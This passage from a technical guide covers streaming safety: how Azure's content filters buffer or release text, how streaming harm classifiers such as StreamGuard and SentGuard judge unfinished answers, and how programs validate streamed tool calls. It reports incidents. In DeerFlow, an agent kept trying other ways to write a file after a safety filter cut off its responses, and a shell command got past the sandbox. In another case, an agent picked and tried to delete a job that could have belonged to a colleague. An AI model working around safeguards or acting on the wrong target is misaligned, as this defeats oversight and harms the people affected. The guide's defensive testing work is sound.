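The way text appears on screen is also poor evidence of whether it was filtered first. Azure's buffered text arrives slowly and in large chunks. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* passes on a fix reported by users, switching to the asynchronous filter, which speeds up the stream but removes the check before display. The page also suggests a smoothing function, which can make a buffered stream look like an unbuffered one.

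A harmless marker phrase gives a more reliable test. The tester invents a phrase, adds it to the filter's blocked terms and asks the model for several paragraphs with the phrase in the middle. The prompt should give the phrase as two halves for the model to join, because if the prompt itself triggers Azure's filter, Azure rejects it before the model writes anything. The tester then records the raw events and their arrival times, before any smoothing, on the same route that users' requests take.

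| What the recording contains | What is running |
|---|---|
| Several chunks without the phrase, then a filter error | buffered filtering |
| The phrase, then a filter error that ends the stream | asynchronous filtering |
| The phrase, a warning and the rest of the answer | reporting without blocking |
| Nothing until the end, then an error | filtering of the whole answer before release |
| The phrase and no warning | no working filter for this phrase on this route |

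In the asynchronous case, the actual exposure is the number of characters between the phrase and the error. This number varies with the phrase's position in its chunk, so the tester should repeat the test with the phrase in different positions. Where the set-up allows, the tester should also run the test with the filter disconnected. If the text still arrives, the filter is not a blocking control, even in buffered mode.

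## Classifiers that judge unfinished text

Whether a filter holds back streamed text or checks it after release, it has to judge an answer that the model hasn't finished. Suppose a user asks the office assistant for password advice for new staff, and the model writes: "The usual way into a stranger's email account is to guess a weak password, so choose a long one." Up to the comma, this could be the start of a guide to breaking into email accounts, but the last five words make it ordinary security advice.

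An answer can also start out harmless and become harmful. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, give the example of an answer that first explains that poaching is illegal and harms local communities, then continues with "However" and a step-by-step guide.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, state the problem formally. Let x be the user's request and y₁, …, y_T the tokens of the answer. At step t, the classifier f computes

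$$(r_t, a_t) = f(x, y_{<t}, y_t),$$

where the judgement r_t is "safe" or "unsafe" and the action a_t is "continue" or "block". The classifier has the request and the first t tokens, but not the rest of the answer. If it blocks, the answer ends there, and nobody finds out whether the next clause would have made it harmless. If it continues, it can change its verdict at the next token, but in asynchronous mode the user already has the text.

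### Why classifiers for whole answers do worse on unfinished ones

The simplest approach is to take a classifier trained on finished answers and run it after every token. Li and colleagues tried this with open models from the Qwen2.5 family, which they had trained to recognise harmful answers. Given finished answers, the seven-billion-parameter version let through 93.3% of the harmless ones. Run after every token, it let through only 63.2% of them, but it caught 98.4% of the harmful answers, up from 92.3%.

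Li and colleagues blame the mismatch between training and use. A classifier trained only on finished answers treats "guess a weak password" as the end of the answer, and an answer that ended there would look like advice for a burglar. But running the classifier after every token also gives it hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm instead of one, and the test doesn't separate the two causes. The 63.2% already reflects a lenient rule, which counted a stop only after the classifier had flagged ten tokens with high confidence.

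Training a classifier only on whole answers can also make it slower to detect harm. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with and without unfinished answers. Including them raised the share of harmful answers caught within the first two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7% on WildGuardTest, a public test set.

### Labelling each word

Li and colleagues' own classifier, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns from labels on individual tokens. Its training set, FineHarm, contains about 29,000 request-answer pairs, and roughly 12,800 of the answers are harmful. Some answers come from an existing safety dataset and others from an uncensored model. Li and colleagues labelled the uncensored model's answers by a majority vote of three moderation tools.

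To label tokens, Li and colleagues first use a language model to mark each sentence as harmful or harmless. They then use a grammar tagger to find the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences, and label them all harmful. The word "email" is therefore labelled harmful only when it appears in a sentence marked harmful, such as one about hacking. They also tried two subtler labelling methods, but classifiers trained on the resulting labels did worse. The comparison scored the classifiers' verdicts on whole answers, so it doesn't show that the individual token labels are right.

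Training minimises a sum of three penalties:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{tok}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{hol}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}}.$$

The first term penalises wrong verdicts on tokens, and the second penalises a wrong verdict on the finished answer. The third penalises contradictions, where the classifier calls an answer harmful but finds no harmful token in it. If c_hol is the estimated probability that the answer is harmful and c_tok is the highest probability for any single token, then

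$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\text{tok}}).$$

With c_hol at 0.9, the penalty is about 1.66 when c_tok is 0.1 and about 0.09 when c_tok is 0.9. The judgment of the whole answer exists only during training, where it pushes the token scores to reflect how such answers tend to end.

In use, the monitor scores every token and stops the answer once it has flagged k of them. The main tests used k = 4. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased the share of stopped answers that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful answers that the monitor caught from about 99% to 91%.

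The largest version caught 97.2% of harmful answers and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. On average, it caught a harmful answer after the first 18% of the text. Harmful answers in FineHarm average about 416 words, so a user reading an unbuffered stream would typically have received about 75 words by then. The test answers come from the same collection as the training answers and were labelled in the same way, so results on other text could well be worse. Li and colleagues call the added delay acceptable but give no figure for it.

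### Forecasting the rest of the answer

StreamGuard, which Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, describe, estimates how harmful the answer is likely to become. Its target for an unfinished answer is

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim q}\left[\,O(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\Vert\, \tilde y)\,\right].$$

Here ỹ is a possible continuation, q is the distribution it comes from, and O is a judge's score for the completed answer, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

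Kavumba and colleagues approximate this average by sampling, because nobody can compute it exactly. Four open models each write four continuations of the unfinished text, an existing classifier scores the 16 completed answers, and the mean score becomes the training target. For example, if four of the 16 continuations of "The usual way into a stranger's email account is" scored 1 (fully harmful) and the rest scored 0 (harmless), the target would be 0.25.

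Another method takes less computation and gives every prefix the label of the answer it came from. Kavumba and colleagues object that this marks "The" as unsafe whenever it opens a harmful answer. With enough training data this problem should largely average out, because "The" also opens many harmless answers. The copied label then estimates the same target, but with more noise because it uses one continuation instead of 16.

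The forecast depends on which models generate the continuations. If the assistant uses a different model, that model may continue the same text differently. The labels also reflect the mistakes of Qwen3Guard, the classifier that scored the continuations, which was made by the developers of the Qwen models.

StreamGuard gives a verdict after every token and blocks after two "unsafe" verdicts in a row. The main test of its timing used 813 harmful answers in which annotators had marked the harmful sentence. A stop counts as on time if it comes before that sentence ends. The eight-billion-parameter version stopped 92.6% of the answers on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which looks for the first token at which an answer has become harmful, stopped 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%.

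The marked sentence is the first one in 91% of these answers. The test therefore contains few answers that start harmless and turn harmful later, the kind where a forecast ought to help most. It also contains no harmless answers, so a classifier that blocked every answer at the second token would get a nearly perfect score.

Kavumba and colleagues measured false alarms on harmless answers from XSTest, a test set full of alarming words in innocent contexts. StreamGuard wrongly stopped 4.5% of them and Qwen3Guard-Stream 4.6%. Using the highest of the 16 scores as the training target instead of the mean raised the on-time rate to 95.1% but raised false alarms to 6.8%. Using the lowest score reduced false alarms to 4.1% and the on-time rate to 82.5%.

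On fast data-centre graphics cards, StreamGuard took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds to reach a verdict, depending on the size of the classifier. A language model with eight billion parameters took 9.8 milliseconds to write a token, so the largest StreamGuard, which is the same size, could only just keep up with it.

### Waiting for the end of a clause

SentGuard is a form of buffered filtering with very small chunks, each a single sentence. When a sentence ends, SentGuard checks everything written so far and releases the sentence only if the verdict is safe. During the check, the model writes the next sentence into a hidden buffer. SentGuard makes fewer decisions than it would if it also checked mid-sentence, and each decision is based on a more complete thought.

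The "sentences" are often only clauses, because the software splits the text at every comma, full stop, question mark and exclamation mark. In the tests, an average answer had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, or about ten tokens per piece. The software also splits numbers, so it would cut 1,250.50 into three pieces. In the password example, SentGuard would have to judge the text at the comma, where it is most misleading.

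SentGuard's training set, StreamSafe, has about 61,500 examples made from 8,900 full conversations. Each harmless answer supplies one early prefix and the full text. Each harmful answer supplies up to two prefixes that end before the first harmful sentence, which are labeled safe. It also supplies a few prefixes that end just after that sentence, along with the full text, all labeled unsafe. SentGuard can also answer "uncertain", which Yu and colleagues' streaming tests mostly treat as unsafe.

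On average across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within their first two pieces of text, or roughly 20 tokens. Because this measure counts from the start of the answer rather than from the first harmful words, stopping an answer at its second piece counts as a success even if nothing harmful appears until the fifth.

SentGuard stopped 7.4% of harmless answers on average. An answer counted as stopped if SentGuard flagged any prefix of it. The rate was 4.5% on WildGuardTest and 15.2% on Safe-RLHF, both public datasets.

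Yu and colleagues simulated the delay using a measured 36 milliseconds per check. If the model stopped and waited for each of the 16 checks, they would add 576 milliseconds. If the model keeps writing while the checks run, only the last check adds delay, as long as each piece takes longer than 36 milliseconds to write. That held at writing speeds up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the checks fell slightly behind and the total delay rose to about 100 milliseconds.

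These figures measure when the answer finishes. Checking also delays the first words, because the user has to wait for the first piece to be generated and checked. At 80 tokens a second, this wait is about 0.16 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for the 200-token chunks in the phone-number example.

### Checking an alarm before acting on it

FreoStream tries to reduce false alarms by adding a second check. Wang and colleagues start from the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream, which has 0.6 billion parameters. When it flags a token, a second version of the same model writes a short prediction of how the answer will continue, reasons about the answer so far together with that prediction, and classifies the result. FreoStream blocks the answer only if both models classify it as unsafe. For the password sentence, the second model might predict advice on choosing a better password and overrule the alarm.

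The second model learned from 6,240 examples. GPT-4o wrote the predictions and the reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared each prediction with the real continuation so that Wang and colleagues could remove poor matches.

GPT-4o answered four sets of sensitive but harmless requests. On average, the original small classifier wrongly blocked 28.4% of the answers, and FreoStream wrongly blocked 7.2%. Without the second verdict, FreoStream's rate was 28.7%, so the improvement comes from that verdict. A larger, eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly blocked 11.4% without any written reasoning. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues report an average of 16.7% for this larger classifier, and they don't explain the difference.

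Wang and colleagues also retrained the first classifier to miss less. When users disguised harmful requests, the share of harmful answers that got through fell from 17.2% to 12.5%. They credit a method that extracts the safety-related part of what the model learns from the reasoning examples. Let g_s be the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the model) from ordinary safety labels, and g_r the gradient from the reasoning examples. The method projects g_r onto g_s and adds the result:

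$$g = g_s + \lambda c\, g_s = (1 + \lambda c)\, g_s, \qquad c \approx \frac{\langle g_r, g_s\rangle}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}.$$

As written, the sum always lies along g_s, so the reasoning examples change the size of each step but add no new direction. The improvement may come from more training on safety labels.

The model keeps writing while the second model checks its text, and that check can be up to 1,024 tokens long. Kavumba and colleagues measured 4.3 milliseconds for one verdict from a classifier the size of the second model. If the second model needs that long for each token, the longest check takes about 4.4 seconds. At 80 tokens a second, the model being checked writes about 350 more tokens in that time. Wang and colleagues report that FreoStream adds little to the total running time, but they don't measure how much harmful text gets out before a stop.

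### Why the figures can't be ranked

The table uses the largest Streaming Content Monitor and StreamGuard, the main SentGuard model, and FreoStream with GPT-4o.

| Classifier | Unit of decision | Harmful answers caught | How early | Harmless answers stopped | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | token, stops at the fourth flag | 97.2% | after 18% of the answer on average | 2.3% | no figure |
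| StreamGuard | token, stops at two flags in a row | 95.1% | 92.6% before the harmful sentence ended | 4.5% | up to 9.5 ms per verdict, in parallel |
| SentGuard | clause or sentence | 90.5% within two pieces | on average at piece 1.7, not counting misses | 7.4% | 36 ms per answer, simulated |
| FreoStream | token, then a written check | 87.5%, all from disguised requests | no figure | 7.2%, all on sensitive subjects | small, shown only in a chart |

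Each row of the table comes from different test answers and uses a different definition of "early", so the table doesn't show that the Streaming Content Monitor is the best.

The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, which three of the four papers include, can look excellent or unusable depending on the test. Yu and colleagues found that it wrongly stopped 3.8% of harmless answers on XSTest and 15.3% on Safe-RLHF. The rate was 22.7% on the hardest of Wang and colleagues' test sets.

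StreamGuard and SentGuard can also be roughly compared on XSTest, because both were tested alongside Qwen3Guard-Stream. Kavumba and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of 4.5% for StreamGuard and 4.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, while Yu and colleagues measured 4.6% for SentGuard and 3.8% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Each under its own test procedure, StreamGuard was about level with Qwen3Guard-Stream and SentGuard was slightly worse. A developer choosing between StreamGuard and SentGuard would have to run both on recorded answers from their own application.

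### False alarms in long answers

Even a very accurate classifier can stop many harmless answers if it makes a decision at every token. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless token in 100,000, and one flag ends the answer. If the errors are independent, the chance that it stops a harmless answer of 2,000 tokens is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{2000} \approx 0.0198,$$

or about 2%. An assistant that writes 10,000 such answers a day would cut off almost 200 of them. To get that down to ten, the classifier could make only one error in about two million tokens.

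In practice, the classifier's errors aren't independent. At token 501, it judges the same text as at token 500 with one token added, so if it was wrong before, it will probably be wrong again. Errors also cluster by subject, since false alarms are much more likely in an answer about password theft than in one about office plants.

When false flags cluster in the same answers, they affect fewer answers. If each affected answer would contain 20 false flags on average, the same error rate per token stops only 0.1% of answers. The 2% is close to the worst case for that error rate. However, clustered false alarms fall mostly on people who often ask about sensitive subjects, such as nurses and security staff.

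Clustering also makes waiting for a second flag less useful than it would be if errors were independent. If a classifier wrongly flagged one token in 100,000 and its errors were independent, two false flags in a row would occur in only one 2,000-token answer in five million. StreamGuard waits for two flags in a row and still stopped 4.5% of the harmless XSTest answers. In a 400-token answer, independent errors would produce that rate only if the classifier wrongly flagged about one token in a hundred. It seems more likely that it misreads some answers for several tokens in a row.

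For the same reason, a false-alarm rate from short test answers doesn't reliably predict the rate on long ones. SentGuard's 7.4% rate comes from answers averaging about 16 pieces, and a 2,000-token answer would have about 200. The rate for the longer answer would stay at 7.4% if the errors in an answer all occurred together, and rise to about 62% if they were independent.

### Harmless text and harmful actions

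Like Azure's standard filter, all four classifiers look for harmful text. StreamSafe's eight categories include violence, self-harm and copyright violation, but none covers an honest mistake. Suppose the office assistant should pay a supplier whose account number ends in 4417, and the model writes this call:

```
{"payee": "Northgate Supplies", "account_ending": "4471", "amount": 1250}
```

If a tool call contains the wrong account for a supplier, even a perfect text classifier would pass it, because the call contains no harmful text. Predicting the rest of the text doesn't help either, since every likely continuation is just as harmless. Finding the error requires comparing the account with the supplier's record, which a classifier that receives only the request and the answer may not have.

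The classifier might even stop the correct payment. StreamSafe has a category for unauthorised disclosure of personal information, including financial details. A call with the right account number also contains such details, and its text doesn't show whether the user was entitled to send them.

Yu and colleagues recommend combining SentGuard with separate permission checks for tools. A program shouldn't treat a clean verdict on the text as permission to make a payment. An alarm is more useful, because the program can respond by holding back any tool call it hasn't started.

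## Deciding that a streamed tool call is complete

A program needs the whole payment call before it can check that the payment goes to the right supplier. The arguments arrive as fragments of JSON, and software can easily mistake an unfinished call for a finished one. Several makers of agent software have published fixes after their software ran tools on incomplete arguments, and their accounts show which checks matter.

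A cautious program takes six steps:

1. Collect the fragments of each call separately.
2. Wait for the call's block to close.
3. Parse the collected string with a strict JSON parser.
4. Check the result against the tool's schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts and their types.
5. Wait for the stop reason and the end of the message.
6. Pass on all the calls in the response, or none of them.

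### What each step catches

Each fragment carries the number of its block, and step 1 sorts the fragments by that number instead of by order of arrival. Suppose the office assistant deletes `/data/a.txt` and `/tmp/b.txt` in one response. If the client attaches the second half of each path to the wrong call, it produces `/data/b.txt` and `/tmp/a.txt`. Both calls are valid JSON with a plausible path, so no later step would reject them.

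Step 2 deals with pauses. A client that has received nothing for a second can't tell whether the model has finished the call or the network is slow. The closing event settles that, but the arguments may still be incomplete. In *Invalid tools arguments for realtime*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user of the company's Realtime interface shows a closing event with these arguments:

```
{"status":"attended","reason":"a
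```

Step 3 rejects that string because a quotation mark and a brace are still open. A programming language's standard parser is not quite strict enough on its own. Python's accepts the same key twice and keeps the second value, so it reads `{"path": "/tmp/a", "path": "/data"}` as `/data`. If another parser keeps the first value, one program may approve `/tmp/a` while the other deletes `/data`. The client should therefore reject duplicate keys, any text after the closing brace, and any result that isn't an object.

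A call to a tool that takes no parameters may arrive with no fragments, leaving an empty string, which a strict parser rejects. For these tools only, the program can read the empty string as `{}`.

Step 4 catches calls that are complete as JSON but lack something the tool needs, such as the amount of a payment. It can't detect a value that was cut short, because the schema requires the path to be a string, and `"/data/old"` is a string whether or not the model was going to write more.

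Step 5 catches complete calls in responses that went wrong later. Suppose the assistant is replacing a report. It writes one call to delete the old version and another to save the new one, but hits the length limit halfway through the second. The deletion call has passed the first four steps. If the program runs it, neither version of the report will exist.

For this reason, step 6 treats the calls in a response as a unit. A program could make an exception for read-only calls.

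For Anthropic's stream, one function can carry out steps 2 to 6 after the stream has ended:

```
def calls_to_pass_on(blocks, stop_reason, message_ended):
    if not message_ended or stop_reason != "tool_use":
        return []
    calls = []
    for block in blocks:
        if block.type != "tool_use":
            continue
        if not block.closed:
            return []
        try:
            args = parse_strict(block.text)
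            check_schema(block.name, args)
        except ValueError:
            return []
        calls.append((block.name, args))
    return calls
```

The function returns an empty list in every doubtful case, including when the program doesn't recognise the stop reason. Any calls it returns are complete, but they still need authorisation before they take effect.

### Arguments that arrive without validation

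Anthropic's servers normally check that each parameter value is valid JSON before streaming it, so the client receives none of a long parameter, such as a whole document, until the model has written all of it.

Developers can turn off buffering and validation for individual tools with the option `eager_input_streaming`. According to Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming*, the fragments then arrive as the model writes them. In Anthropic's example, a tool saves a long poem to a file, and the client can show the poem line by line while the model is still writing it.

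The option changes neither the events nor the way the client joins the fragments, but the joined string may now be invalid even after a normal ending. Anthropic tells developers not to run the tool in that case and to report the failure to the model. The program puts the broken string under a single key and returns it as a tool result marked as an error:

```
{"INVALID_JSON": "<the unparseable input you received>"}
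```

The wrapper shows the model what went wrong and keeps the original text for debugging. The model can then write the call again.

Leaving the option off doesn't guarantee complete arguments. The server validates parameter values one at a time, and the response can still reach its length limit before the next value is complete. Even with buffering, a client might then receive a payment call with a valid payee but no amount.

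The option has little benefit for a deletion or a payment, because the arguments are short and nobody needs to see them as they are generated. It is more useful for a document that the user wants to preview. A reviewer should also check the request headers, because an older beta header turns on fine-grained streaming for every tool that doesn't set the option itself. Setting the option to `false` for a tool overrides the header.

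### Arguments that parse too early

Some client libraries have tried to detect the end of a tool call by parsing the arguments after each fragment. Vercel's AI SDK did this in its component for Groq, a company that hosts models, and treated a call as finished once the arguments collected so far were valid JSON. According to Vercel's March 2026 release note, *@ai-sdk/groq@4.0.0-beta.2*, the library could then run the tool before the remaining arguments had arrived. Vercel labelled the correction a security fix. The component now finalises calls only after reading the whole stream.

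With ordinary arguments, this fault can't occur. The last character of a JSON object is the brace that closes it, so an object with its end missing is never a complete object. To put this more exactly, take an object of n characters with no spaces around it, and let d(k) be the number of braces and square brackets still open after k characters, ignoring any inside quoted strings. Then

$$d(k) \ge 1 \quad \text{for } 1 \le k < n, \qquad d(n) = 0.$$

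Whether a brace belongs to a quoted string depends only on the text before it, so cutting a tool call short doesn't change the count of unclosed braces up to the cut. A strict parser accepts an object only when that count returns to zero, which first happens at the object's last character.

The fault therefore needs an unusual stream or a client that departs from this pattern. There are at least four ways to get one:

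- The provider sends an empty object as a placeholder and the real arguments afterwards. The string `{}` parses immediately, and the client runs the tool with no arguments.
- The provider sends repeated snapshots of the arguments, each closed so that it is valid JSON, and the client replaces the old one each time. An early snapshot may lack a later argument.
- The client parses a bare number instead of an object. If the model is writing 1250, then 1, 12 and 125 are all valid numbers too.
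- The client uses a lenient parser that supplies missing quotation marks and braces, so that almost any unfinished string parses.

Vercel's release note doesn't include an example of a stream that caused the fault. The placeholder seems the most likely trigger, since it requires neither an unusual tool nor a lenient parser. LangChain, another agent library, seems to have had a similar problem with empty arguments, judging by the title of CodSpeed's performance report on a proposed fix, *fix(core): prevent premature tool_call parsing on empty SSE args*.

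Client code can also cause the problem. Each of Anthropic's streamed tool calls opens with an empty input object. If a developer converts that object to text and appends the fragments to it, the client has `{}` before the first argument arrives and `{}{"path": "/data/old-backups/2019"}` at the end. A strict parser rejects the final string, so a client that waits for the block to close would reject the call, but one that parses after every fragment would already have run it with no arguments.

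### Complete calls in failed responses

Waiting for the end of the stream removes all four triggers, but the program still has to check why the stream ended. DeerFlow, an open-source agent framework from ByteDance, didn't check. DeerFlow's *[runtime] Provider safety-filtered LLM responses can still trigger tool execution loops* (2026) describes what happened when a user asked for a summary of the past week's political and economic news.

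The model, Kimi K2.6, searched the web and began saving a report. After that, its responses repeatedly ended with the stop reason `content_filter` and contained calls to write a file or run a shell command, which DeerFlow ran. Each file broke off around the same sentence.

The agent then checked the file's size, found only 2,596 bytes and looked for another way to write it. DeerFlow's sandbox blocked a Python script but let through a shell command, even though the command lacked the marker that should have ended its text. The loop continued until someone cancelled the run.

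DeerFlow traces this to its framework, which ran any tool calls in a response, whatever the stop reason was. Each truncated write must also have reached the tool as usable arguments, so either the provider or later software had closed the unfinished string. Parsing the arguments and checking them against the schema wouldn't have caught the truncation, but checking the stop reason would have, because it was correct.

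Here the fault produced a half-written news report several times. If the model had been trying to send a message, the recipient might have received several broken copies.

DeerFlow has since added a guard that drops the tool calls when a provider stops a response for safety reasons. According to DeerFlow's *Tool-Using Agents Must Handle Provider Safety Termination Signals Correctly*, the guard keeps the text already written and adds an explanation for the user. It logs the names and number of the dropped tools but not their arguments, which may contain the filtered material.

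The guard works only if the developer has enabled it. DeerFlow's *Middlewares* lists a separate component for responses that hit the length limit, but describes it only as recording the event. A developer who wants to block tool calls from those responses should test whether DeerFlow does so.

Vercel made a similar correction in August 2026. According to its release note, *ai@7.0.70*, the AI SDK no longer runs tools automatically when a model call ends with an unsafe finish reason. The note doesn't list the reasons that count as unsafe. For a streamed response, the rule can work only if the library waits for the finish reason before starting a tool. Version 6, by contrast, started each tool as soon as its call was complete.

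### When the stop reason is wrong

The stop reason isn't always reliable either. The developers of Qwen Code, a coding agent, found that some providers reported a normal stop after cutting off a tool call at the length limit. Their client therefore checks for unfinished JSON and fixes the stop reason. It then rejects truncated writes and edits but still runs truncated reads, presumably because a wrong read is easier to correct.

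Users of Google's models have reported a similar problem with ordinary JSON answers. One such report, *Truncated Response Issue with Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview*, describes answers that often broke off even though the finish reason was `STOP`. In its example, the answer used 5,134 tokens and the model's reasoning used 5,928, together less than half the 24,000-token limit.

Strict parsing catches these cases because it doesn't depend on the stop reason the provider reports. In the DeerFlow case, checking the stop reason would have caught what parsing missed. An incomplete call gets past both checks only if something closes the JSON and the provider reports a normal tool request.

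To make this less likely, a developer can add a required field at the end of the schema, such as `"finished": true`. Software that merely closes an open string wouldn't add the field, so the call would fail the schema check. This works only if the model writes the fields in the schema's order, and it adds a few tokens to each call.

A broken connection can also look like a model error. In May 2026, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that attempts to write a long file sometimes failed because the path and contents were missing. According to the editor's logs, the server had ended the stream early with an error and without the usual end-of-turn message, and an attempt to write the same file succeeded seconds later.

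Cursor's schema check prevented a tool call with missing fields from writing a file. But the error message was the same as if the model had omitted two arguments, and it didn't indicate that the stream had broken. The program should distinguish between the two failures. If the connection broke, it can repeat the request unchanged, provided no other tool from the response has started. If the model left out a field, the program should send the error to the model.

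A retry with the same length limit may fail in the same way. *fix(core): recover from truncated tool calls via multi-turn continuation* (wenshao, 2026) describes file writes in Qwen Code that failed because the required path was missing. The agent already retried truncated responses with a limit of 64,000 tokens, but some models can write 128,000, and some files didn't fit even then. The proposed solution is to let the model continue over several turns. That is safer than guessing the missing text, but the program should repeat all six steps on the assembled call.

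### Repairing cut-off arguments

Many programs use JSON repair on a broken call, adding missing quotation marks, commas or braces until the string parses. This is often harmless when the call is complete and the model has made a small mistake. But when the end of the call is missing, repair can produce a valid command that the model never wrote.

Suppose the user asks the office assistant to delete the backups from 2019, and the model calls a `delete_folder` tool with these arguments:

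```
{"path": "/data/old-backups/2019"}
```

The string has 34 characters, so the response can break off after any number from 0 to 33. A strict parser rejects all 34 unfinished versions. Now suppose the program closes any open string and adds the missing brace. The result depends entirely on where the cut falls:

| Characters received | Path after repair | What the call would delete |
|---|---|---|
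| 11 | `/` | everything on the computer |
| 15 | `/data` | all the data |
| 19 | `/data/old` | a different folder, if one exists |
| 27 | `/data/old-backups` | the backups from every year |
| 31 | `/data/old-backups/201` | probably nothing |
| 32 or 33 | `/data/old-backups/2019` | the right folder |

21 of the cuts produce a path that is too short but not empty. Five of these paths (`/`, `/data`, `/data/`, `/data/old-backups` and `/data/old-backups/`) lead to folders that must exist if the intended one does. All 21 pass the schema check because each path is a string.

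Shortening a path is dangerous because a shorter path usually covers more files. Shortening can change other arguments just as badly. An amount of 1250 can become 12, and "We accept the offer, provided that you lower the price" can become "We accept the offer".

When a response hits its length limit partway through a parameter, Anthropic leaves the developer to choose between retrying with a higher limit and repairing the partial input. Repair should be allowed only for some tools, because repairing the path of a file to be deleted is far riskier than repairing a draft poem.

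BitFun, an open-source agent program, has such a restriction. Its agent would reach the length limit while writing a long file, receive an error about invalid JSON, start again and hit the same limit. In May 2026 BitFun adopted a change by the user nonoqing that repairs truncated arguments, but only for file-writing tools. Truncated calls for shell commands, edits and delegated tasks still fail, because acting on part of a command, or on part of the passage an edit is meant to replace, could do the wrong thing.

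The repair closes an open string and any open brackets, but it doesn't fill in a value if the text stops after a comma or colon. BitFun also marks the call as recovered and warns the model, which can then add the missing part of the file instead of starting again.

This is a sensible compromise for a new file in a folder that the user can restore. It is riskier if the tool overwrites an existing file, because an incomplete document then replaces a complete one. If the model writes the contents first and the path second, the output might also be cut off partway through the path, and a repaired call could save a complete file in the wrong place. A safer rule would allow repair only when the path is complete and the contents are the unfinished field.

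LiveKit's framework for voice agents goes further and repairs the arguments of any tool. It accepts calls that are missing the final brace or have unquoted keys. In one of its test cases, the arguments of a tool that removes an item from an order contain stray formatting markers. The framework strips the markers, recovers the order number and runs the tool.

In that example, the whole order number has arrived and the repair gets it right. But the same repair also silently accepts a number with its last digits missing. LiveKit's framework also replaces the broken string in the conversation record with the repaired one, because some providers return an error if the history contains invalid JSON. When the model processes the record on its next turn, nothing there shows that its original call was incomplete.

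Some programs do more than close brackets. *atomcode-core 4.23.1*, the code of a coding agent, first tries a general repair. For file edits, it then tries a method designed for source code with unescaped quotation marks. As a last resort, it searches the broken text for anything that looks like a key and a value. Each successive attempt recovers more calls but relies more on guesswork.

The crudest way to handle broken arguments is to replace them with an empty object. *Tool Call Didn't Pass Parameters Properly*, a support thread for the voice-assistant company Vapi, describes an assistant that had to speak and write a call with nine arguments in a single response of at most 250 tokens. The response hit the limit before the final brace, the software replaced the unfinished arguments with `{}`, and the customer's server rejected the call. Vapi advised raising the limit to at least 1,000 tokens.

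The server could reject `{}` if required arguments were missing. But a reviewer discussing a change that Ja-Crispy had proposed for Google's Agent Development Kit pointed out that a tool with only optional arguments would accept the empty object. Ja-Crispy agreed that this was a risk. For example, a tool called `delete_drafts` might have two optional filters, for folder and age. If it received `{}`, it would delete every draft.

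The program should therefore reject a truncated call to any tool with side effects and ask the model to write it again. This adds one round, which may take a few seconds. If a developer lets the program repair truncated calls to harmless tools, the log should keep the original string and record that the program changed it.

### Cutting a recorded stream at every byte

These faults are easy to miss in ordinary testing because most responses end normally. A tester can produce the bad endings deliberately by altering a recorded stream. The tester can first replace every tool with a stub that only records each call and its arguments, then replay the altered versions and count how many calls run.

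The first series imitates a broken connection. The tester replays the first byte of the recording and closes the connection, then does the same with the first two bytes, and so on. No tool should run until the client has received the whole recording, including the blank line that completes the final event.

The second series of replays imitates a provider that cuts the tool call's arguments short but ends the stream properly. The tester shortens the arguments in the recording and leaves the later events as they were, except for the stop reason, which varies between replays. Closing the connection early wouldn't reproduce this failure, because the final events would never arrive.

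The arguments for the `delete_folder` call have 35 versions, counting the complete one. Anthropic has seven stop reasons, and the tester should add an invented one and a stream that ends without any. That makes 35 × 9 = 315 replays. Only the replay with the complete arguments and the stop reason `tool_use` should lead to a call.

The table shows the results four kinds of client would produce. All four check that the path is a string. "Repair" means closing the open string and adding the missing brace.

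| Client | Calls run | Calls that should not have run |
|---|---|---|
| strict parsing, waits for `tool_use` | 1 | 0 |
| strict parsing, ignores the stop reason | 9 | 8 |
| repair, waits for `tool_use` | 25 | 24 |
| repair, ignores the stop reason | 225 | 224 |

A correct stop-reason check doesn't make repair safe. With the third client, if the provider wrongly reports a normal tool request, 22 of the 25 calls have the wrong path, and one of those paths is empty.

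A third series of tests delivers the complete recording in two pieces, splitting it at a different byte each time. For every split, the call should run exactly once with the same arguments. The recording should include a folder name such as "Müller" as ordinary text, because "ü" takes two bytes in UTF-8. If the split falls between those bytes, a client that decodes each piece separately can damage the letter and then look for a folder that doesn't exist.

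The tester should repeat all three series with a few difficult recordings. One should send `{}` before the real arguments, which would expose the early finalisation that Vercel fixed. Another should alternate between fragments of two calls. A third should contain a deletion followed by a long write. If the tester cuts that write short, neither the write nor the deletion should run.

A client that never runs tools would pass most of these tests. The list in DeerFlow's issue therefore includes a normal response whose tool call must still run, and a filtered response with no tool calls, which must still give the user a readable answer.

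## Controls that can stop a tool call before it takes effect

A tool call can be complete, fit its schema and arrive with the stop reason `tool_use`, and still pay the wrong supplier. If the office assistant writes 4471 instead of 4417 at the end of an account number, the stream contains the same events in the same order as for the correct payment. The stop reason shows only that the model has finished generating the request, so a person or another system still has to decide whether to carry it out.

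Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a typical case, adapted from the company's incident log. A user told an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared group of computers. The agent looked through the jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to a colleague, and a tool call can be perfectly formed even when it targets the wrong job.

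The model's judgement offers some protection, since a model will often request confirmation before making a doubtful payment. A separate check is meant for cases where that judgement fails.

A control can block an effect only if it meets three conditions:

1. Every path to the effect passes through it.
2. It decides before the effect happens.
3. If it returns an error, times out or gives no answer, the effect doesn't happen.

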